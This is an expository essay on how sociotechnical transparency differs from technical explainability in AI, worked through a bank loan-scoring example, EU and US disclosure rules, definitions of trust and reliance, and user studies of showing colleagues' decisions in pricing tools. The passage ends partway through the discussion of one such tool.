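# Sociotechnical transparency in AI: how it differs from explainability and how user involvement affects trust

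## What explanation, transparency and trust mean for AI systems

An AI system is transparent when people can find out what they need to know about it and make sense of what they find. The best-known form of transparency is technical explainability, the degree to which people can get understandable reasons for a model's outputs, drawn from the model itself. Sociotechnical transparency is broader and also makes visible the people, practices and institutions that use and govern the system. Much of the interest in both comes from the common assumption that users will trust a system more once they can see how it works. Testing that assumption requires being clear about what users are shown and what "trust" means.

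Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 a year applies to a bank for a loan. The bank scores her application with a statistical model trained on the records of earlier borrowers, and refuses the loan because her score is below its cut-off. The bank could give her several kinds of information about the decision, each of which answers a different question. It could show her the score, the model's code, or a list of the factors that counted most against her. It could tell her the income at which it would have approved the loan. It could also tell her who set the cut-off, how often the model is wrong and where to complain.

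Courts have faced a smaller version of the same problem. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as too weak. (Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog.) An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) then ruled on what this requires. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used, and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result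 could be a suitable way to do this. Simply sending her the algorithm would not be, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible enough to count as an explanation.

### Why people call a trained model a black box

A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inner workings are hidden. Some lending software is not a black box. For example, a program that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy follows a rule that one person wrote and another can read. To build a machine-learning model, by contrast, developers feed it the records of past borrowers, including who repaid, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those records. Nobody picks the individual numbers, and a single one rarely stands for anything a loan officer would recognise. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual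 Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that a modern model can have millions of these interdependent numbers, and that it is extremely hard to convey them to a layperson in a way that lets her reason about what the model will do.

Complexity is only one reason why a model may be opaque. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, also list secrecy, where the owner withholds information to protect intellectual property or to stop people gaming the system, and the viewer's lack of technical skill. A court order can force disclosure, and an expert adviser can make up for missing skill, but neither helps much when experts can't understand the model either. The list also implies that a secret ten-line scorecard is as opaque to the applicant as a large neural network. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose work Hayes and colleagues discuss,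 defines a process as opaque *to* a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter.

### What a technical explanation tells the applicant

Many explanation methods examine how a model's output changes with its inputs, called features, without inspecting the model's internals. Features might include income or length of employment. A feature-importance score measures how much each feature contributed to one output. A popular method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. SHAP measures how much the output changes when the model is given a feature's actual value, and averages that change over every order in which the features could be supplied.

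Suppose, for example, that the model uses only income and length of employment, and that a typical applicant scores 600 and our applicant scores 530. With her income and a typical length of employment, the score is 560. With her length of employment and a typical income, it is 590. Adding her income first therefore lowers the score by 40 points (600 to 560), and adding it second lowers it by 60 (590 to 530), so income's share is the average, 50. Adding her length of employment lowers the score by 10 points if done first and 30 if done second, so its share is 20. The two shares add up to the 70-point difference between her score and the typical applicant's.

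So she learns that her income counted against her more than her short time in the job, but not how much more she would have to earn. The score also doesn't show that low income makes people default, because it describes how the model behaves, and the model may be wrong about the world.

American credit law has long required a similar but rougher kind of explanation. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. The lender may not simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The commentary also allows the lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too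 short. One method it accepts for finding the reasons is to identify where her points fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) observe that a comparison with averages identifies her worst deficiencies, which may not be the ones she could most easily fix.

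A counterfactual explanation shows a person what she could change to get a different decision. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed the idea for automated decisions, give the example of a bank that refuses an applicant a loan because she earns £30,000 but would have approved it if she earned £45,000. The explanation changes the values of some variables, holds all the others constant, and gives the different result that follows. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The bank can provide this explanation without disclosing its model, which is a large part of the appeal to business. Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time.

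It serves the last of these best, but even there it can mislead. Suppose the applicant takes the advice and finds a job that pays £45,000. Her length of employment drops to zero, and the model may reject her again. If she had stayed in her job and waited for a modest raise, both features would have improved and she might have been approved on less than £45,000. Barocas and colleagues use a similar case to show that "all else constant" is often unrealistic, because a person's actions seldom change only one feature. The advice also assumes that the bank will still be using the same model when she reapplies.

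A confidence score is the simplest of the common explanations and gives the least information about why the model produced its output. It is a number, often between 0 and 1, that measures how strongly the model favours that output. If a model labels a loan applicant a likely defaulter with a confidence of 0.8, and its scores are accurate, about 80 of every 100 applicants with that label and score would default. The score is of some use to a bank employee deciding which applications to review again, but the applicant can do very little with it. A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong output, so someone has to check the scores against what borrowers later did.

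### Transparent to whom, and for what

The bank's full algorithm can fail as an explanation where one sentence about income succeeds, so transparency cannot be a matter of how much the bank discloses. Hayes and colleagues define transparency as a relation between a thing, X, an audience, A, and that audience's purpose, P. X is transparent when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to A, and sufficient for P. Information is available if it exists and accessible if the audience can get it, so a fairness audit that a company refuses to release is available but not accessible. Whether information is understandable depends on what the audience can follow, and whether it is relevant depends on the question the audience is asking.

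The other two terms can vary while the bank and its model stay the same. If the applicant wants to contest the refusal (that is P) and the bank's file wrongly contains someone else's missed payments, she needs to see which data the bank used. The counterfactual about her income could be true and still leave the error undiscovered. If she wants a loan next year and her file is accurate, the counterfactual helps and the list of data mostly does not.

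An explanation given to one applicant, however clear, is nearly useless to a civil-society group that wants to know whether the bank's scoring discriminates. Hayes and colleagues suggest that such a group might need details of the training data, the bank's procedures for acting on scores, and a comparison of scores across personal characteristics. The source code may be enough for an engineer looking for a bug, but it would tell most applicants nothing.

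Under this definition, transparency differs from openness, which is an attitude of the disclosing party. A bank can publish everything it has without helping its customers understand more, and a leak can make a secretive organisation more transparent against its will. Trade secrets need not prevent transparency either, although companies often present them as an absolute obstacle. The CJEU ruled that a company claiming such secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court is then a second audience in the definition's terms.

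The definition leaves open who chooses P. In practice, it is often the lender. Barocas and colleagues warn that partial disclosure puts the applicant at the lender's mercy, because the lender decides which features to mention and may have interests of its own. For example, a bank that does not want anyone to examine its data can appear helpful by offering advice about income instead.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

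The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Vulnerability requires something to lose, so trust in this sense always involves stakes for the trusting person. Three perceptions of the other party contribute to trust: ability (competence in a particular domain), benevolence (wanting to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit in it), and integrity (holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable).

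Some of these can be present without the others. Our applicant may believe that the bank predicts defaults well and treats everyone by the same rules, and still doubt that it cares what happens to her. Being able to predict what the bank will do is also not enough for her to trust it. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict what this boss will do, but they wouldn't choose to confide in him. Mayer and colleagues also allow for a general propensity to trust other people, which varies from person to person and differs from a general attitude toward AI.

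The definition is hard to apply to software because it assumes a party that seems to act of its own will, and a scoring model has no will. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people use automated systems, replaces ability with performance (what the system does and how reliably), integrity with process (how it works and whether that suits the situation), and benevolence with purpose (why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended). The last substitution is the most awkward because purpose leads back to people. If the applicant doubts anyone's goodwill, it is the bank's or the software supplier's, and a feature-importance score provides no evidence about either's goodwill.

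Trustworthiness is how able, well-meaning and principled the trusted party really is, whatever anyone believes about it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which they class as an attitude, because other factors intervene between the two. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, a loan officer whose manager forbids her to overrule the model relies on it every day, whatever she thinks of it. An experiment that counts how often people follow a system's advice therefore measures reliance, and any conclusion about trust requires further evidence. The loan applicant is affected by the model's output but hardly relies on it, because it is the bank that acts on it.

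People can also trust a system too much. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Lee and See contrast this with operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* uses the term automation bias for deferring to a system even when contrary evidence is available. On this view, the aim is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system can do.

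Suppose the bank's model gets 80 of every 100 applications right. A loan officer who expects it to get 95 right overtrusts it, and one who expects it to get only 60 right distrusts it. An explanation that increased both officers' trust would improve the second officer's judgement of the model and worsen the first's.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups, though. Suppose another model is right about 90 of every 100 salaried applicants and 60 of every 100 self-employed ones, and the bank sees equal numbers of each. An officer who expects it to be right about 75 of every 100 in both groups has the correct average but is off by 15 points for each group. If her own judgement is right about 70 of every 100 applicants in either group, following the model for 200 applications gives her 150 correct decisions. Following it only for salaried applicants and using her own judgement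 for the rest gives 160. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that tracks such differences within a system. In lending, the true accuracy figures are hard to obtain because a bank rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

### Where the word "sociotechnical" comes from

The term "sociotechnical" came out of research on British coal mining by Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery at the Tavistock Institute in London. In a 1951 paper, Trist and Bamforth studied what happened when mines brought in machinery for cutting and moving coal. Small groups of miners had previously done the whole job and supervised themselves. The new method split the job into single tasks spread across shifts, and the problems that followed had as much to do with breaking up the groups as with the equipment. The Tavistock researchers concluded that designers should plan the machinery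 and the organisation of the work together. A sociotechnical system is a set of tools along with the people, tasks and rules that make them produce a result. The bank's lending operation includes the model, the agency that supplies the data, the manager who sets the cut-off, the officer who may have the power to overrule a score, and whoever handles complaints. If the manager raised the cut-off last month, that may be the whole reason for the refusal, and studying the model would not reveal it.

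## What sociotechnical transparency adds to explaining the model

Suppose the manager raised the cut-off from 520 to 540 last month. The applicant, who scored 530, would have got her loan before the change but does not get it now. The SHAP breakdown of her score would have been the same before the change, so no explanation of the model can account for the difference in the decision.

Sociotechnical transparency is the visibility of an AI system together with the people, practices and institutions that use and govern it. In terms of Hayes and colleagues' definition, it expands what is meant to be transparent from the model alone to a bank's whole lending operation, including the model. A bank that describes everything except the model is therefore only partly transparent in this sense.

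The source of the information distinguishes sociotechnical transparency from explainability well enough. A feature-importance score comes from the model, regardless of who reads it or how they interpret it, while the date on which the manager moved the cut-off comes from the bank. Even the most technical explanation may still have a social side, because according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), explainability itself develops out of the interaction between the information a system provides and how users interpret and use it.

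"Sociotechnical transparency" is not a standard term. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, argue for "transparency in AI" as a wider concept than algorithmic transparency. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, prefer "meaningful transparency". They object that most work on explaining AI is hard for lay people to follow, covers only the model, and gives people no way to change anything. They also cite the suggestion that the many uses of "transparency" have a family resemblance rather than an exact shared definition.

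### Four ways of dividing the ground

Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz (2023), in *Three Levels of AI Transparency*, object that AI researchers often use "transparency" to mean only algorithmic transparency. They add interaction transparency, which concerns the user, and social transparency, which concerns society at large. At the bank, the SHAP breakdown would count as algorithmic transparency, the way the refusal letter presents it as interaction transparency, and published figures on whom the bank turns down as social transparency. (Other researchers use "social transparency" more narrowly, for showing users what other people did with a system's outputs.) The manager's cut-off is harder to place, because the bank falls between the user and society at large. Haresamudram and colleagues also hold that building trust in AI requires attention to all three levels, an empirical claim that needs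 evidence beyond the classification itself.

Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues (2024) treat the organisation separately from the software in *Through the Looking-Glass*, which is about workplace software that mines a company's documents, emails and meeting transcripts to work out who knows about what. An employee who searches for a topic may then see a list of supposed experts. System transparency covers how the software works, including which data it reads and how it ranks people. Procedural transparency covers how the organisation uses it: who sees the rankings, what they do with them, and which norms apply. The manager's cut-off belongs under procedural transparency. The paper also includes transparency of outcomes, which covers the long-run effects on the company and its staff. For example, an employee who finds herself missing from a list of experts may start writing more documents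 to get onto it, whether or not anyone needs them.

In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart make a different distinction, between seeing *into* a technology and seeing *through* it. They call the first reflective transparency, and it is what people usually demand of AI. They call the second transparency-in-use. Philosophers of technology have long called a tool transparent in this second sense when its skilled user stops noticing it, as a carpenter attends to the nail and forgets the hammer. The two conflict because seeing into a system requires paying attention to it, which stops the user from seeing through it.

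For Andrada and colleagues, reflective transparency covers more than algorithms and data. It includes information transparency, which is disclosure that helps people judge whether a system is fair, safe or fit for its purpose. It also includes material transparency, about the hardware, the energy it uses and the labour behind it, and transformational transparency, about how heavy use affects the user. Satellite navigation, for instance, may change how well people find their own way. They treat all of these as relations between a technology and particular people, and they focus on what those people can see in practice. The loan applicant is not helped if only a superhuman mind could understand the bank's model.

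Some terms in this literature have different meanings in different papers. For Andrada and colleagues, seeing through a system means no longer noticing it. For Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues, it means seeing your co-workers, or yourself, as the system represents them, and they want people to notice the distortion. "Procedural transparency" also has two meanings. In *Through the Looking-Glass* it concerns an organisation's use of a system, while Andrada and colleagues adopt an older usage in which it means how fluently someone can operate a device.

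The number of categories isn't settled either. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023) divide the field into explanation, mediation, literacy and legal trade-offs in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, a chapter that shares three authors with *Three Levels*. Mediation is the choice of words, symbols and pictures used to convey an explanation. They single it out partly because of a finding that even data scientists trusted visual explanations too much and failed to notice when a model wasn't working properly. Literacy is what the audience needs to know already. They warn that calls for more AI literacy can shift the work of scrutiny from companies and authorities onto individual users.

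These schemes mostly serve different purposes, so there is little need to choose between them. The distinction between system and procedural transparency is probably the most useful for someone deciding whether to act on an output, because they can use it to work out whom to ask. The developer should know how the model ranks or scores people, but only the organisation knows what it does with the result.

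### The argument for looking beyond the model

The case for the wider concept comes down to a short argument:

1. People who receive an output from an AI system ask why they should act on it.
2. Part of the answer lies outside the model.
3. A technical explanation contains only information from the model.
4. So a technical explanation cannot fully answer them.

Premise 3 is true by definition and the conclusion follows, so any dispute has to be about premises 1 and 2.

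Premise 1 is false if it is meant to cover everybody. An engineer looking for a bug wants a complete technical account of how the model arrived at its output. The premise is more plausible for people who have to make a decision and could lose something by it. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues list questions that an employee might ask when the software names an expert, such as how reliable the link is between this person and the topic, what she has done to support it, and whether she would mind being contacted. Most of the group works at Microsoft, and they drew up the list from a literature review and discussions with AI researchers there. They did not observe employees using the software, so the list is evidence that such questions make sense, but not of how often people ask them.

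The raised cut-off shows that premise 2 holds in at least one case. Accuracy is a more general example. People deciding whether to act on a score need to know how often such scores turn out to be right, and they can't learn that from the model itself, however well they understand it. Murray-Rust and colleagues, writing about public services, cite other facts that can stay obscure: the public purpose for which an authority developed an algorithm, the contract terms on who owns the data, and any plans for checking the results afterwards.

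How much of the answer lies outside the model also depends on which comparison the person has in mind. Larsson and colleagues cite the computer scientist Tim Miller, who argues that people usually want to know why one thing happened *instead of* another. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and accepted her neighbour, the answer may well be in the model. If she asks why it refused her when it accepted someone with the same score in the spring, she needs to hear about the manager.

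Developers could make explainability cover more of this by moving it into the model. For example, if the bank made the cut-off one of the inputs, a feature-importance score could reflect the change. But someone would still have to decide when to change that input, and the applicant could ask about that decision instead.

The conclusion that explaining the model "cannot fully answer" a person's question is modest, because the explanation may still answer nearly all of it. When a chess player asks why a program recommends a move, most of what she wants to know is in the lines of play the program examined. More of the answer lies outside the model when other people's decisions have more influence on the output and on what happens next, and in lending, hiring or welfare that influence is large. The argument also doesn't show that people will be better off with the rest of the answer, since they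 may ignore or misread it.

### Four test cases

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues imagine an English-speaking company whose real expert on some topic writes in Japanese. Suppose the company's expert-finder follows a simple rule and ranks employees by how many English documents they have written on the topic. An employee who needs help sees a colleague at the top of the list with 40 documents, next to a note that explains the rule. The note is complete and true, but she still contacts the wrong person because it doesn't tell her that the expert writes in Japanese. The word "English" is a clue only if she already knows that someone in the company works on the topic in another language. Her colleague also gets extra work that someone else could do better. A better explanation of the system would not have helped, because no part of it was a black box.

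**Full context with an unexplained model.** Suppose a loan officer knows who built the bank's model and who set the cut-off, has read the outside audit, and can see what her colleagues did with similar scores. (Designers have built displays that show who did what with earlier outputs, when and why, and others that tell users about a system's certification.) The bank once lent to 100 applicants like the one in front of her regardless of their scores, and the model had predicted 85 of them correctly. That is a decent reason to rely on the model in general, but she still can't tell whether it is wrong about this applicant. If the score is low because the file contains someone else's missed payments, a list of the factors that counted most could have shown "missed payments", and the applicant could have objected.

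People can fill some of this gap for one another. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, argues that other people, as well as the AI system itself, should help explain what the system does. Herrmann also observes that trust can pass along a chain, as when one person trusts a system because she trusts a colleague who trusts it. But if nobody in the chain can see into the model, the colleague's confidence rests on the same 85 out of 100. Context can justify relying on the model in general, but catching a mistake in a single case will often require an explanation of that output.

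A driver following Google Maps is a problem for premise 1, because she uses it so fluently that she stops noticing it and isn't asking why. Andrada and colleagues use her to argue that more visibility is not always better. A navigation system that kept interrupting her with changes to the route would probably be dangerous. While driving, she needs to see through the system to where she is going. When she plans the trip the evening before, she may well want to know why the system prefers one route, or to change how it chooses, and a good design can let her do so then. More generally, they claim that people need transparency-in-use to act fluently, and reflective transparency to think about how they act and change it.

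People can use a technology without noticing it and still have little ability to inspect it. Andrada and colleagues give the example of Edgerank, an algorithm that Facebook used to decide which posts each user saw. People read their friends' posts without any sense of an algorithm in between, and had little chance to find out how it chose or to adjust it. Like the driver, they had no questions while using the technology, but they would have had more trouble getting answers if they did. Andrada and colleagues worry that people who rely on fluent but closed systems may come to act in biased ways that they can't detect. Their argument is philosophical, and they offer no measurements of drivers or Facebook users, but it gives a reason to judge a tool partly by whether its users can stop and examine it when they want to.

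An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that takes steps toward a goal. In a multi-agent system, several agents split up a task and pass messages to one another. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology organisation who had built such systems and used them in their daily work. Eight had technical roles, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had other roles, such as designer or product manager. The researchers recorded nine hours of interviews and looked for recurring themes.

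The builders meant different things by transparency for different audiences. For developers, it meant being able to trace each step to find faults. One participant wanted to know what information an agent had whenever it made a decision, because that was where something could go wrong. For users, it meant a plain statement of what the system can and cannot do, a summary of its purpose, or a picture of the agents at work, perhaps as a scrollable group chat. For governance, it meant a record of the data behind an answer and documentation of a model's training data, suitable uses and likely biases. Naik and colleagues point out that these needs can conflict. The detail a developer wants may overwhelm a user, and a summary simple enough for a user may leave out what an auditor has to check.

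The "catch-22" in the title came from one participant, who said that businesses need transparency to trust such a system in the long run, but mostly want to know that it works when they are first deciding whether to adopt it. Another participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. If so, they may not have recorded the log needed to explain the fault.

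The participant who described the catch-22 also expected users to react first with "prove it". This gives premise 1 a little support, because users who say that want evidence of performance more than an explanation of how the system works. But it is only a builder's guess about users. Naik and colleagues interviewed only people who had built a system, and they did not measure trust or how transparent any system was. They also expect views to change as the technology matures.

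Systems with several agents also complicate the definition. Even if each of five agents has a perfect explanation of its own output, a mistake can still arise between them when one passes on a wrong figure and the next uses it without checking. To find the mistake, someone needs the log of their messages. The log is technical because it describes the system rather than people or institutions, but it doesn't explain any single model. It serves much the same purpose as knowing who in the bank passed what to whom. Explaining each model in such a system therefore leaves out part of what happened, even before any people are involved.

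### Objections and replies

A designer could fairly complain that the phrase "the people, practices and institutions" around a system doesn't help much in deciding what to put on a screen. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues list about 30 questions for one type of workplace software, and a screen that answered them all would be unreadable. Larsson and colleagues cite research on a similar problem, in which users found the amount of online privacy information overwhelming and ended up disregarding it.

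Herrmann's eight rules of thumb are more usable. Herrmann and colleagues developed them by grouping 173 items from 17 papers and checking the groups against 306 problems from 13 real cases in fields such as health care and manufacturing. Herrmann later revised the rules for AI after reviewing 18 papers on guidelines and principles. Under the rule on visibility, people should be able to see how work involving AI is progressing, but only as far as this matters to their task and privacy allows, which excludes a good deal. They should also be able to tell which of their colleagues' contributions came from AI, and to find out whose interests shaped how the system was designed and chosen. Only one of the 13 cases involved AI, so the evidence that the rules suit it is weaker than it may appear.

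Murray-Rust and colleagues choose what to show by a different test, under which transparency is meaningful only if it is technically possible to produce, connects with people's lives and gives them some way to act. By that test, the bank should tell the applicant where to complain before it tells her who supplied the software. The designer's objection seems right about the bare definition, which specifies where to look but not what to show. Knowing the audience and their goals narrows that choice, as it does for technical explanations.

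A more serious difficulty, which Ananny and Crawford raise in *Seeing without knowing*, is that people can see a system without knowing how it works or being able to govern it. They describe ten limits of transparency as an ideal, some of which concern understanding. Engineers with complete access to a system may still be unable to say why it fails, and if the system keeps learning, a snapshot of it soon goes out of date. Other limits concern power. Exposure works by shame, so it may not change a company that can tolerate the publicity. Transparency can also leave oversight to individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it and work out what to do about it.

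This objection applies to sociotechnical transparency as much as to explainability. An applicant who learns that a particular manager raised the cut-off still has no say over where it should be. Ananny and Crawford partly support the wider concept, since they recommend looking *across* a system, at how its people and technology connect, as well as inside it. But they don't think looking is enough, and they are surely right.

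But information does sometimes lead to control, if the people who get it are able to use it. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers had no way of sharing information about the people who hired them. The researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman developed Turkopticon, a tool that let workers see which employers had treated others badly. It also put workers in touch with one another, so they could act together to get better jobs. A lone worker with the same information could have avoided a bad employer but would have had little hope of changing one. The example is a reason to ask which group could act on any given disclosure, though it doesn't show that disclosure usually works.

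Andrada and colleagues note that designers may select the information they release to protect a competitive advantage or to steer users. Disclosing information about the organisation as well as the model gives a provider more to select from. A bank can write truthfully and at length about its ethics committee and complaints team without ever publishing an error rate. It can also hide an awkward fact by releasing more than anyone can read. Even a sincere disclosure can backfire. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues give the example of a notice saying that an expert-finding tool offers only a partial view of an employee's contributions. A manager who reads it may conclude that the tool does offer *some* view of the employee's performance, and start using it to assess her.

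Explanations are selective, which is a good reason not to let the provider alone choose what they include. Outsiders can sometimes collect the information themselves, as the workers using Turkopticon did. Otherwise, someone else can decide what the provider has to reveal. Guidelines from the EU-funded project PANELFIT call for organisations to explain how far an AI system shapes their decisions, what design choices went into it and why they use it at all. A provider might prefer to skip these questions about the organisation, and guidelines cannot force anyone to answer them.

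### What the EU AI Act requires

The GDPR already requires transparency about the processing of personal data. Felzmann, Fosch Villaronga and colleagues find that the regulation focuses on providing information and explanation, although whether these work depends heavily on context. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, adds duties toward several audiences.

The EU AI Act's strictest transparency rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score people's creditworthiness. The supplier of a credit-scoring system must make it clear enough for a bank to interpret its outputs, and must provide instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and how people should oversee it. A bank that uses the system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. If a decision based on the output has legal or similarly significant effects on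 someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation, unless other EU law already gives them that right.

Chatbot suppliers must also make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial.

Under the Act's original timetable, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk requirements, which for credit scoring would mean a start date of 2 December 2027 at the latest. Lenders can check the current consolidated text for their deadline.

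The applicant can ask for an explanation, which must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role is procedural transparency, as Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues use the term, because it concerns what the bank does with the score. For instance, she could find out whether an officer reviewed her case or the decision was based on the score alone. The Act does not specify whether the bank must also tell her that the cut-off went up last month.

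## Showing users how other people have used the system

The AI Act gives the right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision. The bank's loan officer has a different problem. She has to decide what to do about a score of 530, and her colleagues may be more help than the model. Perhaps three of them overruled similar scores last year because the applicants had just moved to better jobs, and all three borrowers are repaying their loans. If she knew that, she would probably look at this applicant's job history before refusing the loan.

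Social transparency shows users what other people did with a system's outputs, when and why. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Expanding Explainability*, adapted the idea for AI from earlier research on online networks whose members could see one another's activity. They define an explanation as any answer to a why-question, such as "Why should I accept this recommendation?", so they count social transparency as a way of explaining an AI system even though the information doesn't come from the model.

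### The pricing screen

Ehsan, Liao and colleagues began with four workshops, where they asked 21 people from eight technology companies what they would want to know about an AI system's other users. All the participants used AI systems at work or had some other stake in them. They wanted to know *who* did *what* with the system, *when*, and *why*, which they named the "4W".

The researchers then drew a mock-up of a pricing tool. The user plays a salesperson who has to quote a client, Scout Inc., a price for security software. The screen has five blocks, and an interviewer reveals them one at a time because people in the pilot studies found the whole screen too cluttered.

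1. The first block is an ordinary technical explanation. It gives the AI's recommended price, $100, and lists the features behind it, such as the seller's quota and the cost of the product.
2. The second block summarises how many teammates received the AI's recommendation in the past and how many sold at the recommended price. More than 65% had rejected it, according to Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, a later essay that discusses the same screen.
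3. The remaining three blocks each describe one colleague's decision. The user sees the colleague's name, photograph and job title (who), whether they accepted the AI's price and whether the sale went through (what), the date (when), and a short comment giving their reasons (why). The colleague in the last block is Jess, a director, who sold at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic.

Jess's comment shows that the design can add information the model lacks. A model trained before the pandemic has no feature for a sudden budget crisis, so a list of its most important features could be accurate even if the price was far too high.

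The last four blocks also need no access to the model's internals. Ehsan and Riedl think this makes social transparency especially useful for large language models, which companies usually run on their own servers. Access might not help most users anyway. Ehsan and Riedl ask what a teenager doing his homework with ChatGPT would gain from learning what activates neuron 2142. Their point seems right, but the display works only if other people have already dealt with a similar output. Colleagues who price the same software for similar clients will build up a useful record, while people using a chatbot that answers a different question every time will have much less to compare.

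### How 29 people responded

Ehsan, Liao and colleagues interviewed 29 people from six companies by video call. Eight worked in sales, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or health care as designers, data scientists or analysts. Each participant saw the first block, named a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. They did both again after seeing the other four blocks.

| | After the AI's price and explanation | After colleagues' decisions as well |
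|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.7 | $73.8 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.2 | $15.8 |
| Mean confidence | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Twenty-six of the 29 participants lowered their price, and 24 became more confident. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues suggest that the added context made people price more cautiously and feel surer of their decisions. The spread of prices, measured by standard deviation, also fell by almost three-quarters. This could be a good sign, because people who learn the same relevant facts should choose more similar prices, but it would also happen if everyone copied the same three colleagues.

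The participants said they valued the "crew knowledge" in the comments, meaning the informal know-how that a team picks up on the job. It included knowledge about clients and about what the company would tolerate. One seller complained that his real pricing tool came with a confidence level and "gibberish that the engineers will understand", and said he could use it only because other sellers gave him the background.

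Participants also ranked the four Ws by importance. On average, they ranked "what" happened (1.90) and "why" (1.97) well above "who" made the decision (3.03) and "when" (3.10).

### Trusting the AI less and oneself more

Some participants said that by the end they trusted the AI less and themselves more. This may be a good result if the goal is calibrated trust, though it is a bad one for a company that wants its staff to trust its software.

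Say a seller assumes that the AI's recommended price wins the contract 80 times out of 100, but for clients whose budgets have just collapsed it actually wins 30. After reading Jess's comment, she should trust the price less for those clients, and she can reasonably be more confident in her own price because she now has information that the model lacks. She has no reason to trust the AI less for clients who are doing well. One seller in the study drew this distinction, accepting that an earlier client had good reason not to pay the recommended price but pointing out that the current client was growing and should pay something closer to it.

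Nobody can say whether the participants' trust became better calibrated overall, because Scout Inc. is fictional and there was no correct price. The 65% rejection rate is also weaker evidence against the AI than it looks, because it shows how often colleagues rejected the price, not whether the price was wrong. For example, 100 sellers with similar clients might get a recommendation of $100. Sixty-five reject it and charge $75, and 52 of them make the sale. The other 35 charge $100, and 28 of them make the sale. Both groups succeed 80% of the time, so the sellers who rejected the AI's price earned $25 less per sale without selling more often. A newcomer who saw only the rejection rate would learn to distrust a tool that was working well. The 4W design partly guards against this by including the outcome of each sale under "what".

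Social transparency can also raise trust through the kind of chain between colleagues that Herrmann describes. Participants spoke of "transitive trust", which forms faster than a judgement based on the system's record.

### Kuro, a tool that sellers ignored

Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023) report in *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* that a real company later built a similar display. The "sociotechnical gap" is Ackerman's term for the divide between what people need from a system socially and what the technology can support. The gap never closes for good because social life is fluid and software is rigid. Ehsan, Saha and colleagues therefore recommend mapping it before trying to narrow it. They examine technical factors (the data, the model and its explanations) and social ones (users' trust, what users need to act on an explanation, and the organisation's values).

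The company, given the pseudonym SalesCorp, had spent $5 million on Kuro, an AI tool that recommended prices for sales typically worth between $500,000 and $2 million. Kuro was 90% accurate, and it showed each recommendation with a confidence score and the three features that most influenced the price. But only 10% of the sellers used Kuro, and only 2% of those users found it useful.

SalesCorp brought in one of the paper's authors, who worked with the company for a year. Experienced sellers turned out to ignore Kuro because they thought they knew better. Less experienced sellers tended to see it as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it altogether. In Lee and See's terms, they trusted Kuro but did not rely on it.

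Sellers also faced more practical obstacles. A seller who overrode Kuro's price faced audits and escalations, and junior sellers didn't know how big a change was acceptable. The confidence score didn't help, and one seller asked, "Confidence with respect to what?" A team of about five typically served each client, and sellers would walk over to one another for advice, but Kuro was designed as if each seller worked alone.

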